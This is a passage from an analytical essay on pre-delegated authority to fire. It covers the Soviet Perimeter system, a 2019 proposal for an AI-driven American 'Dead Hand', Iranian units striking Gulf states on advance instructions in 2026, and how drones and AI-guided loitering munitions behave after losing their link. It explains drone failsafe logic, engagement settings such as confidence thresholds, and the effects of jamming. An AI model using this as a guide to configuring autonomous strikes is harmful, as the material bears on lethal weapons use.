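The dates also fit Surikov's account. Hines places the rejection after September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff, and Perimeter went on duty with a crew the following year. Specialists have still disagreed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites Blair and the military historian Steven Zaloga for the view that the automatic trigger did become operational.

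Podvig's chapter describes an automatic design in which the leader could start a countdown at the first signs of an attack. If the warning turned out to be false, he would send an order to stop. If no such order arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch. The planners dropped this idea partly because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process. If a leader had started the countdown on a false alarm and then lost his connection to the command post, he could not have cancelled the launch, and a nuclear war would have begun.

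Soviet designers considered an automatic Perimeter and worked out at least one version in detail. They may have built a prototype, but they probably never put it on duty. Some of the confusion comes from the word "automatic", since everything after the crew's decision can run without people. The planners cut out the missile crews because, as Beudot notes, many officers who received a launch order in exercises tried to call headquarters to check that it was genuine.

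### Which conditions could fail?

When Perimeter has a crew, a launch needs advance permission, detected explosions, lost contact with command and a human decision, all at the same time. On paper this is stricter than Eisenhower's Atlantic instructions, under which lost contact seems to have counted as evidence of an attack.

The leaders could presumably withdraw their permission whenever they could reach the bunker, but while they can reach it, the working link blocks a launch anyway. Withdrawal therefore matters only if they do it before contact breaks. The public accounts mention no expiry date, so if the leaders switched Perimeter on during a crisis and everyone forgot to switch it off afterward, the permission might still be in force when a cable failed a year later.

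Lost contact is the easiest condition to meet by accident. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Russia's central command system periodically dropped into a neutral state in the 1990s, in which it could not send orders. In January 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned President Boris Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee the controls were reliable.

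The explosion sensors are harder to set off falsely. An earthquake, for example, shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered only that the system was off outside a crisis. But an accidental nuclear explosion of one of the Soviet Union's own warheads would set off all the sensors and might also cut the links to Moscow.

The sensors and the links can therefore fail together, so requiring both a detection and a loss of contact is a much weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that during a crisis the chance of a false detection is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of losing contact is 1 in 100. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in a million crises. If whatever causes the false detection also cuts the links half the time, they coincide once in 20,000, or fifty times as often. Adding more sensors of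 the same kind would not remove the problem.

Even if the sensors correctly detected an attack, they could not identify the attacker. Soviet leaders also worried about China, and a Chinese bomb would trigger the sensors just as an American one would.

### What could the crew do?

The crew were the only part of the system that could question whether to launch. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to fire because there would be little point with half the world already destroyed. Hoffman was less hopeful and expected a well-drilled crew to push the button once it had completed its short checklist.

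Soviet officers sometimes hesitated. Beudot, citing Hoffman's book, describes an occasion when the forces went on high alert by accident, and all but one officer either did nothing or called headquarters to check. That is encouraging, but the system would have put the officers in the Perimeter bunker in charge because headquarters did not answer, so they would have had nobody to call.

According to Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*, Perimeter would shut down if the General Staff's war room was still connected and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* repeats Thompson's passage.

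The accounts are less clear about what happens if contact is lost and then restored. If the conditions work as described, the crew would lose its authority when contact returned and could wait for instructions. This would help only if contact returned before the command rockets launched. After that, silo missiles could launch as soon as they received the signal, and only the bombers could still be recalled.

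### Did it make a false warning less dangerous?

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely because it gave a frightened leader an alternative to launching at once. A leader who sees a missile warning would otherwise have to fire within minutes or risk losing the ability to fire at all. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. A false alarm then passes without a launch, and the country still retaliates against a real attack even if it kills him.

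Suppose a leader must decide whether to launch immediately on a warning of attack. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real and *r* the chance that the country can still retaliate if he waits. Let *V* be the value he places on retaliating after a real attack, and *C* the harm of launching on a false alarm. Launching immediately looks better to him only if *p*(1 − *r*)*V* > (1 − *p*)*C*. If *V* and *C* are equal and *r* is 2 percent, he launches once *p* passes about 50 percent. If Perimeter raises *r* to 80 percent, *p* has to pass about 83 percent. A warning he considers 60 percent likely to be real would make him launch in the first case and wait in the second.

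This is a good argument, and the rejected countdown design shows that the planners considered false warnings. But it does not seem to have changed how the forces prepared to fight. Korobushin told Hines that the main objective had been to launch as soon as an attack was detected. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm them about 14 minutes before. An order from Moscow could then reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

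Russia kept this launch-on-warning posture after the Soviet collapse. On 25 January 1995 its radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile from an American submarine, and the alert activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. The deadline still applied even though Perimeter had been on duty for about a decade. Yeltsin waited, but there is no evidence that Perimeter was the reason.

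Switching the system on also carries a risk that Yarynich's argument leaves out. To protect himself against a false warning, the leader grants the permission that is normally withheld to guard against a mistaken launch. He does so in a crisis, when damaged communication links and nuclear accidents are most likely.

### A deterrent nobody had heard of

Secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent, just as it had weakened Eisenhower's instructions, and the Soviet Union hid the system even from its own diplomats. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when engineers were creating the system, who said nobody ever told him about it. Yarynich once told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity", and in the early 1990s he cautiously shared details with Blair,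 who made them public.

The secrecy does less to weaken the argument that Perimeter allowed calmer decisions, because that argument depends on what leaders in Moscow believed about their own forces, and they knew about the system. The wish for calmer decisions may also help explain why nobody announced Perimeter, since a government that mainly wanted to reassure itself had little reason to reveal bunkers and rockets that the enemy could attack.

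### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, put radio transmitters on rockets and later on Minuteman missiles. If normal communications failed, a crew could record a launch order on the transmitter and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the message to American forces from high above the Earth.

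Korobushin said that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed a "similar but better" answer to an American system that used the president's recorded voice. He called the American system "L-492" and described it as a flying command centre, but the US Air Force's designation for its command rockets was 494L, so he may have confused two programmes.

The American rockets only relayed an order. They had no sensors to detect an attack, and losing contact with Washington did not give their crews authority to send a launch message. The forces that received the message also had to check that it was genuine and carry it out themselves, whereas a Perimeter rocket could launch the surviving silo missiles directly. Presidential pre-delegation was a separate arrangement from the rockets.

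### The 2019 proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. They said new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. They suggested an artificial intelligence system that could do all of this quickly, using responses that humans had chosen beforehand.

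This would have gone further than the Perimeter that Yarynich described. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions on home territory, so a faulty radar alone cannot trigger it. A system meant to respond within a shrinking warning time has to act on the warning itself, which can be wrong. Beudot cites more than 100 errors in the American warning system over one eighteen-month period.

Luke O'Brien's article *Whither Skynet?* rejected the idea in the same publication the following month. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also responded that September, saying he supported military AI as strongly as anyone but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back. Members of Congress have since proposed a law to ban AI from making launch decisions.

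The United States also has less need for such a system than the Soviet Union had. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack is unlikely to find them. The submarines would still need a valid order to launch, so an attack on the leadership remains a danger, but the measures that made pre-delegation less necessary also reduce that danger. Lowther and McGiffin's point about time is stronger for land-based missiles, which an attacker can destroy before they launch.

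### What is known about Perimeter now

Russia has confirmed that Perimeter exists but has published little about how it works. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was still on combat duty. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, treats its characteristics as unknown and the reports that it runs on artificial intelligence as unconfirmed. He also notes that Russia was introducing a new generation of command equipment able to send orders directly to missile launchers, which would make launch crews less important even in normal operation.

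In November 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was, according to the Kremlin's account of the meeting (The Moscow Times, 2020).

On 31 July 2025, after Donald Trump mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India, Dmitry Medvedev threatened him with Perimeter by its nickname. Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and jokingly called it nonexistent. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions".

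The exchange shows that Russian politicians now use Perimeter as a public deterrent, as Yarynich had wanted, but it doesn't show the system's condition in 2025 or 2026. Medvedev did not mention a crew, and the best public evidence that a crew makes the decision is still the testimony of Yarynich and the officials Hines interviewed in the early 1990s.

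## What happened when Iranian units fought on advance instructions in 2026?

No government has ever used nuclear pre-delegation in a war. Iranian units did use conventional missiles and drones on advance instructions after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day, drones hit a port in Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington, and Iran's foreign minister said the strike "was not our choice". A week into the war, Iran's president apologised to neighbouring countries and announced an order to stop attacking them, but the attacks continued.

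Outsiders disagree about whether Tehran had lost control of its forces or was only pretending that it had. Local commanders probably had authority to fire without asking. But the long campaign against the Gulf states looks more like the policy of the top generals, whom the civilian leaders could not overrule.

### The mosaic defence

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards) is separate from Iran's regular army and controls the country's ballistic missiles. It answered only to Khamenei. In 2005 it announced a doctrine called mosaic defence. General Mohammad Jafari, then head of the Guards' strategy centre and later their commander, was the doctrine's lead author, according to Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine*. The Guards reorganised into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and 30 for the provinces. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) dates the reorganisation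 to September 2008 and describes each command as free to operate in its own zone without authorisation from the centre.

Iranian planners had watched Saddam Hussein's highly centralised army collapse within weeks in 2003, and they wanted provinces that could keep fighting an invading army if Tehran fell. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist, explained in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* that provincial commanders cut off from the capital could still make decisions and hold their forces together.

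A commander who misjudges an ambush in his own province does limited damage, but one with the same freedom to fire missiles that reach other countries can bring a new enemy into the war. Connell warned around 2010 that decentralisation could lead to unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf.

By 2026 each command had its own intelligence, weapons and command system, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026). Former Guards members said in The Economist's *The Revolutionary Guards are taking over Iran* that after Israel killed many commanders in a 12-day war in June 2025, each of the 31 districts received its own missiles and drones, a bank of targets, and autonomy to use them if communications or central command failed.

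The delegated authority also did not depend on individual commanders surviving. Reuters (2026) reported that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the war, and a deputy defence minister said on television that every commander had named successors three ranks down, so when an airstrike killed a commander, his authority passed to the next officer.

None of this had worked well in June 2025. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, argue that the Israeli killings left command positions vacant and that Iran's salvos became less coordinated as the war went on. They think Iran fully implemented the doctrine only in 2026, when it had time to prepare during the American military build-up.

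### From Khamenei's death to the strikes on Oman

The first day's airstrikes also killed the Guards' commander, the chief of the General Staff and the defence minister. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates that day, and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. President Masoud Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei and the senior cleric Ali Reza Arafi took over Khamenei's duties as a three-man council.

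On 1 March two drones hit the Omani port of Duqm. One struck workers' housing and injured a man, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, according to Argus Media's *Oman reports first drone attack amid regional tensions* (2026). Oman had mediated a round of nuclear talks three days earlier.

The same day, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi answered questions on Al Jazeera about the strike. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him most fully. Araghchi described the units as "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were acting on "general instructions" given in advance. He also said the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so at least some messages were getting through.

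That day he also boasted on X that "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" let Iran decide when and how the war would end, so he was using the doctrine to threaten Washington as well as to make excuses to Oman.

Attacks on Oman continued after the warning about targets. On 3 March drones attacked Duqm again and hit a fuel tank, according to Iran International's *Fuel tank hit at Oman’s Duqm port in drone attack* (2026). Omani forces intercepted two more drones in the southern province of Dhofar, and a third crashed near the port of Salalah, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026).

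### An order to stop, with an exception

The council decided on 6 March to suspend attacks on neighbouring countries, and Pezeshkian announced the decision in a video the next morning. According to *Iranian President’s Apology Showcases Leadership Rifts* (Nikounazar and Boxerman, 2026), he said the armed forces had acted on their own authority because their commanders were dead. He said that from then on they should not attack neighbours "unless we are attacked by those countries" (translation from Associated Press, *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities*, 2026).

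Hours later the Guards announced a drone strike on Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi that American forces use. *Iran apologises to Gulf but war still rages across region* (Gebeily, Pamuk and Cornwell, 2026) also describes an attack on a base in Bahrain.

A commander trying to work out what his government wanted that week would have heard all of the following:

| Date | Speaker | Position | Reported by |
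|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Araghchi, foreign minister | The government did not choose to strike Oman | Arab Times |
| 3 March | Armed Forces General Staff | Iran has not struck Oman at all | Daily Sabah |
| 7 March, morning | Pezeshkian, president | Iran apologises and will stop, unless attacks come from those countries | Associated Press |
| 7 March, later | Pezeshkian again | Iran has not attacked its neighbours (no apology) | Nikounazar and Boxerman |
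| 7 March | Abolfazl Shekarchi, armed forces spokesman | Iran has hit only countries that gave America space to attack it | Associated Press |
| 7 March | Mohseni-Ejei, judiciary chief and council member | Heavy strikes will continue on countries whose territory the enemy uses | Gebeily and colleagues |

The exception could nullify the whole order, because the forces that were told to stop also supplied the evidence that the exception applied. Associated Press reported that the American strikes were not coming from the Gulf states under attack, but Mohseni-Ejei said that evidence from Iran's armed forces showed that strikes were coming from some countries in the region.

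It was also unclear who could give a binding order. The council held the supreme leader's powers, but one of its three members was publicly contradicting another. On 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader, which ended the council's role two days after its decision. It is not publicly known whether he confirmed the order or dropped it.

The Iranian units had human commanders who could use their own judgment. An officer on the Gulf coast could watch the president's video, notice that the council was divided, and either hold his fire or pick the statement that suited him. The Iranian case is therefore evidence of how advance orders persist among people, but it is little evidence of how a drone's software would behave after losing contact.

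### Did the attacks fall, and could the order have arrived?

Attacks on the Emirates fell, but the decline began before the order. Emirati forces reported intercepting 541 drones over the first two days, or about 270 a day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* (2026). The count was 119 on 7 March, according to To Vima's *Iran Apologises to Gulf States as War Escalates Regionwide*, and 39 on 11 March, according to the institute's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 11, 2026*.

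Interception counts are an imperfect measure of launches, and they vary a lot from day to day. American and Israeli aircraft were also destroying launchers throughout, so the numbers would probably have fallen even without the order. Even if the order had some effect, it did not protect Oman, where drones hit fuel tanks at Salalah on 11 March, according to Iran International's *GCC condemns Iran over Oman port strike* (2026).

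The order may not have reached everyone. *Iran's Fractured Leadership is Struggling to Coordinate, Officials Say* (Bergman, Goldman and Barnes, 2026) reports that surviving leaders could not meet in person and were reluctant to make calls because they feared Israel or the United States would intercept the calls and bomb the callers. Some commanders had reportedly stopped going to their bases, which would make it hard for their own side to find them.

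But commanders had slower ways to reach their units. Robert Tollast, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, suggested in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, and mentioned reports of a military fibre-optic network. On 22 March the commander of the Guards' ground forces visited units in western and northwestern Iran, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 22, 2026*.

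A broken communications link could easily explain a strike on 1 March. Unless the unit was in hiding, it is a weaker explanation for a strike on 11 March, because a courier can drive from Tehran to the Gulf coast in about a day.

### Had Tehran lost control?

One reason to think Tehran had lost control is the attack on Oman. Hitting the mediator gained Tehran very little and angered a government it might need. American officials told Bergman and colleagues that Iran had built a system before the war that let local commanders make their own strike decisions, and that regional commands were hitting back without coordinating with one another. Kasra Aarabi, who researches the Guards at a US-based group opposed to Iran's nuclear programme, told Reuters that increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might mean the command structure was starting to degrade. Reuters added that the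 attacks might also reflect a deliberate strategy.

Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues the opposite, on the grounds that disorganised units would have launched sporadically, whereas Iran hit four Gulf states on a large scale within hours, after repeatedly threatening to make any war a regional one. This shows that somebody planned the attacks but leaves open whether anybody could stop them, because 31 commands working through target lists written months earlier would produce much the same opening salvo.

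There are better reasons to doubt that Tehran was helpless:

- **The generals said they knew what their units had done.** The General Staff flatly denied any strike on Oman. If it had lost touch with its units, it couldn't have known that.
- **The attacks were useful.** Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* judges that Iran's strongest strategy was to spread the war's costs to Gulf capitals, shipping and energy markets. Even Duqm was a plausible target for a planner, since the US Navy has had regular access to the port since 2019.
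- **Some central control survived.** The Economist describes a defence council that selected targets and directed strikes, and reports a belief among Iran-watchers that the Guards kept firm control of the longest-range missiles. Drones and shorter-range missiles, which are enough to reach the Gulf states, were the weapons most likely to be in local hands.

Araghchi's statement is weaker evidence than later accounts suggest. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) concludes that cut-off units escalated further than Tehran intended, and quotes Araghchi as saying that they "could not be reached directly". Those words are not in the fuller quotation of the interview. They closely resemble the Soufan Center's paraphrase of him, which may have become a quotation as analysts repeated it. Araghchi did say that the forces had already been told to be careful, which suggests that they could be reached.

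"Tehran" probably wasn't a single actor, though both readings treat it as one. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Iranian opposition media reported in April that Pezeshkian had accused Ahmad Vahidi, the new head of the Guards, and Ali Abdollahi Aliabadi, the new chief of the General Staff, of "unilaterally" escalating strikes on the Gulf states. If the report is true, Pezeshkian privately blamed generals in the capital for what he had publicly blamed on leaderless units.

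The rest of the evidence best fits a mixed explanation. The first strike on Duqm may well have been a local decision under the advance instructions, but the continuing attacks on the Gulf states had support at the top of the Revolutionary Guards, and the president lacked the power to end them.

Iranian records could settle the matter. Target lists would show whether Duqm and Salalah were on them before the war. Comparing launch logs with the time each command received the 7 March order would show whether officers fired without knowing about the order or disobeyed it. Attacks should have stopped province by province as messengers arrived if communications had failed, or everywhere at once, when the centre chose, if it was in control. It would also help to know whether anyone punished the officer who sent the drones to Duqm.

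The Guards later found a way to keep attacks deniable without giving up control of them. According to unnamed sources whose account the Institute for the Study of War summarises, the Guards ran cells of five to ten Iraqi fighters who wore civilian clothes, bypassed their own militia leaders and reported directly to the head of the Guards' mission in Iraq. Reuters reported that such cells had formed to attack Gulf countries between late April and mid-May. This suggests that the Guards wanted to hit the Gulf states and avoid the blame, but it doesn't prove that Araghchi's explanation in March was a cover story.

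### The August reorganisation

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April but were at war again by August. On 10 August Mojtaba Khamenei instructed Aliabadi to finish merging the General Staff, which sets military policy, with the Khatam ol Anbia headquarters, which runs wartime operations. Khamenei's father had separated them in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the aim was to speed up wartime decisions and improve coordination between the Guards and the regular army, after two wars in which the killing of commanders had disrupted both.

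In December 2025, before any drone hit Oman, the institute relayed unverified reports that the elder Khamenei was considering the merger, so it may not have been an admission that the advance instructions had got out of hand. Joining two headquarters also does not by itself take authority away from the 31 commands below them.

Appointments announced the same day formally confirmed Vahidi and Aliabadi, the two men Pezeshkian had reportedly blamed, in their posts. This is stronger evidence of how the leadership viewed the Gulf strikes, because it probably would not have confirmed the two men if it considered the strikes a breach of orders. However, the institute could not verify that Mojtaba Khamenei had made the appointments himself.

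## What do today's drones and missiles do when they lose contact?

A drone that loses its link can only follow its settings. Civilian drones typically hover, fly home or land. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards weapons that finish the attack on their own, and by the summer of 2026 Ukrainian forces were launching thousands of them.

### From silence to action

Engineers build lost-link behaviour as a state machine: the drone is always in one of a few modes, and particular events move it from one mode to another. Military designs are mostly secret, but two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, publish theirs. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives this sequence for a drone that loses its data link to the ground:

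1. The connection drops and a timer starts.
2. If the timer runs out before the link returns, the drone goes into hold. A quadcopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles.
3. It waits there for a second set period, so that the operator has time to notice and take over.
4. It then carries out whatever action the operator chose beforehand, which can be to keep holding, return, land, stop the motors or end the flight. Ending the flight shuts off the controllers and may release a parachute.

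The operator can also turn the response off or exempt particular modes, so that a drone on a preplanned mission continues after losing contact. If two failures trigger different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one.

ArduPilot uses a heartbeat, a regular signal from the ground station, to detect lost contact. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives a default timeout of five seconds, after which a copter can return, land, brake or continue its mission, depending on the settings. The heartbeat shows only that the ground station's software is running and in range. The operator may have left the room or been relieved of command. The failsafe also stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, so launching a drone without a link will not trigger it.

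When a PX4 drone under manual control loses contact with its pilot, it keeps following the last known stick position until a timeout expires, which is why the PX4 manual recommends a short timeout. At 20 metres a second, a drone with a two-second timeout flies 40 metres on an instruction the pilot may already have tried to change.

When contact returns, an ArduPilot copter stays in its failsafe mode until somebody selects another. An enemy who switches a jammer on and off can therefore send the copter home but can't make it resume its mission. Oktenli recommended similar caution for weapons that regain contact.

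Manufacturers' default responses to lost contact tend to be cautious. Skydio, an American drone maker, lists "return" as the default link-loss action for its X10D, under a setting it has since replaced. Time limits get less attention. PX4 can send a drone home after a maximum flight time, which is a crude way to make a mission expire, but the feature is off by default.

Carrying on is sometimes the safer choice. In a forum post, *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, the owner of a 7.5-kilogram aircraft says it lost its link and switched to hold, as instructed. The software cut the throttle to zero, and the aircraft stalled in the turn and crashed. The owner planned to disable the hold response so that the aircraft would fly on next time.

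Returning home also requires the drone to know where it is. If a jammer blocks satellite navigation as well as the radio link, PX4 tries to return, lands the drone where it is if that fails, and just descends if it can't do either. A drone set to return home may therefore land near the people who jammed it, so an army that has lost drones this way has a reason to choose a different setting.

These settings control where the aircraft goes. Other software controls whether it may attack, and someone has to connect the two. The setting "continue the mission" is harmless on a crop survey, but it is fail-deadly if the drone carries a warhead and the last point on its route is a target.

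### Turning an engagement order into data

A brigade commander can tell a lieutenant to destroy any missile launchers in the valley that morning. Software needs the same permission as a set of values. For the drone in the valley, they might look like this:

| Setting | Value | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Mobile missile launcher | Whether the crew is surrendering |
| Area | A polygon around the valley | A field hospital that moved in overnight |
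| Time window | 06:00 to 12:00 | A ceasefire signed at 07:20 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.90 | How many similar trucks are on the road |
| Attacks allowed | 2 | Whether the first one achieved the purpose |
| If the link is lost | Continue | Why the link was lost |

Fielded systems already use some of these settings. Ukraine's defence ministry describes one example in *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). An operator flies a strike drone to a designated target grid, where the onboard computer takes over, looks for types of equipment it has been trained to recognise, marks one and dives. The grid corresponds to the area in the table, and the trained types correspond to the target class.

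The confidence threshold is the easiest setting to misread. The software scores how closely an object resembles the target class and attacks only if the score is above the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90 percent of attacks will hit the right thing. Suppose a valley contains 5 launchers and 195 ordinary heavy trucks, and at this threshold the software detects 90 percent of the launchers but mistakes 2 percent of the trucks for launchers. On average, it will flag 4.5 launchers and 3.9 trucks, so nearly half of its possible targets will be trucks.

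A higher threshold would spare more trucks but miss more launchers. The limit on attacks caps the damage however bad the recognition is. A ceasefire would probably make mistaken attacks more likely, because civilian traffic returns to the roads while the threshold stays where the commander left it.

The enemy can also make targets harder to recognize. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts think are meant to confuse software trained on ordinary shapes and camouflage. The ministry's answer is to check several indicators at once, including an object's shape, surface texture and heat.

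### What happens to "hostile intent"

Some rules of engagement depend on what a person is about to do. American forces may defend themselves against hostile intent, which their standing rules define roughly as the threat of imminent force against them or the people they protect. A soldier at a checkpoint might have to judge whether a man walking towards him with a rifle shows hostile intent. The soldier can shout, raise his weapon, fire a warning shot and watch how the man responds. He may also know that shepherds in the district carry rifles.

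No sensor measures intent, so a programmer has to substitute things a sensor can measure, such as an object shaped like a rifle, a closing distance and a speed. The shepherd meets all three conditions, while a man approaching at a stroll with a bomb hidden under his coat meets only one. More conditions would fix particular mistakes, but the soldier was relying on being able to challenge the man and wait for an answer, which a small attack drone usually cannot do.

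The commander will probably give up on intent and write a target class instead. The rule "attack those who are about to attack you" then becomes "attack missile launchers", which depends on what an object is rather than on anyone's conduct. A launcher still belongs to that class when its crew has climbed out with a white flag, or when it is parked under a ceasefire and its crew no longer intends to fire.

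People get this wrong too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a soldier's case for human judgement, but as its title indicates, that judgement can fail badly.

### What is left for the machine to decide

Weapons that work without a link differ greatly in how much they still have to decide once it has gone.

| Weapon | What people have already decided | What the software still decides |
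|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone homing on a chosen target | The individual target | How to reach it, and which object in view is the chosen one |
| Loitering weapon searching an area | The kind of target, the area and the period | Which object to attack, and when |
| Group of drones sharing out targets | The kind of target, the area, the period and perhaps a total number of attacks | Which objects to attack, which drone attacks each one, and when to stop |

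Many missiles never have a communication link with their operator. A soldier firing an American Javelin locks its seeker onto a tank before launch, and nobody can call the missile back afterwards. The Javelin is a semi-autonomous weapon, which means it is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. Many Ukrainian attack drones now finish their flights in a similar way. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact.

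A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for its order to become outdated. A ceasefire could begin in those 18 seconds, but circumstances can also change while a rifle bullet is in flight.

The limit on what the software decides is less firm than the definition suggests. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that the guidance system has a memory of cars and motorcycles, and that if he sets his aiming point two or three kilometres from a car, the drone adjusts to the car by itself. If that car is the only one on the road, Mex has in effect chosen it, but if there are three, the software may be choosing among them.

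A loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds a target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, searches for radar signals, and when it detects a type it is programmed to attack, it dives on the transmitter. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of radar, but they needn't know which radar it will hit or whether it will find one. That makes it an autonomous weapon, even without modern AI.

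The Harpy's targets are comparatively easy to recognise, because a military radar's transmissions identify it, while a lorry driver gives off no similar signal. The enemy can also avoid attack by switching the radar off. But a crew that switches it back on after a ceasefire, perhaps only to watch for violations, sends out the same signal as before. The longer the weapon can stay in the air, the more time there is for the order to attack to become outdated.

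The task is harder for Ukraine's Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, because it uses cameras to find vehicles. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* puts the drone's average distance for acquiring a target at 300 to 500 metres and mentions reports of misses when the automatic lock-on failed to allow for small obstacles.

It is uncertain who makes the final choice in a Hornet strike. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, but the defence ministry's description of its long-range drones does not mention an operator approving the marked target. An Azov corps officer said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that his unit uses both the AI tools and the operator. These accounts can be consistent while the drone is in contact with its operator. Once it loses contact, the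 only human decision left is the earlier one to send it to that grid.

Drones in a group, such as the ten in the Bakhmut test, also have to coordinate with each other. Suppose a commander allows ten one-way attack drones a total of two attacks. The drones can keep a shared count while they can communicate with each other. If jamming cuts those links as well, each drone can count only its own attacks, and all ten may strike.

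The commander can prevent this by giving two named drones permission for one attack each. But if the enemy shoots those two down, the other eight will not attack. This is the always/never dilemma again on the scale of a single patrol. Groups do have one advantage, which is that a recall that reaches any one drone can spread to the others if they can still communicate and verify that it is genuine.

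### How jamming pushed the decision on board

Pilots steer small first-person-view drones through a video link, and by 2024 they were missing most of their targets. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor put the hit rate at 30 to 50 percent for most units and as low as 10 percent for new pilots. The official named jamming as the main cause of the misses and predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 percent.

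*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised hit rates even more, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the number of drones a unit needs for each hit from about seven to about 1.3. Even half that improvement would matter to any commander short of drones and pilots.

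It may well be smaller. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison in which similar pilots attack similar targets with and without the software. Officials and manufacturers also want the technology to look good. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles moving over rough ground.

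The scale of use is better evidence that it works. Pavlov and Hunder report that by November 2025 Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI targeting spread on a large scale in 2025 among short-range drones and in 2026 among the mid-range drones that attack supply convoys.

An unnamed defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in the three months to early September, or over a hundred a day, and that most Hornet strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The 10,000 figure is for drones used, not targets hit. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites an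 estimated hit rate of more than 80 percent from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel may want to frighten the Russian army into improving its defences, though it has no interest in advertising a Ukrainian weapon.

Russian security officials seem to have noticed the same change. Rozouvan cites a source quoted by the state news agency Tass, who said that most of the Ukrainian drones fly preprogrammed routes autonomously, while some of those sent against high-value targets remain under active control. If that is right, Ukrainian commanders still keep a person in control of some drones when a mistake or a miss would matter most.

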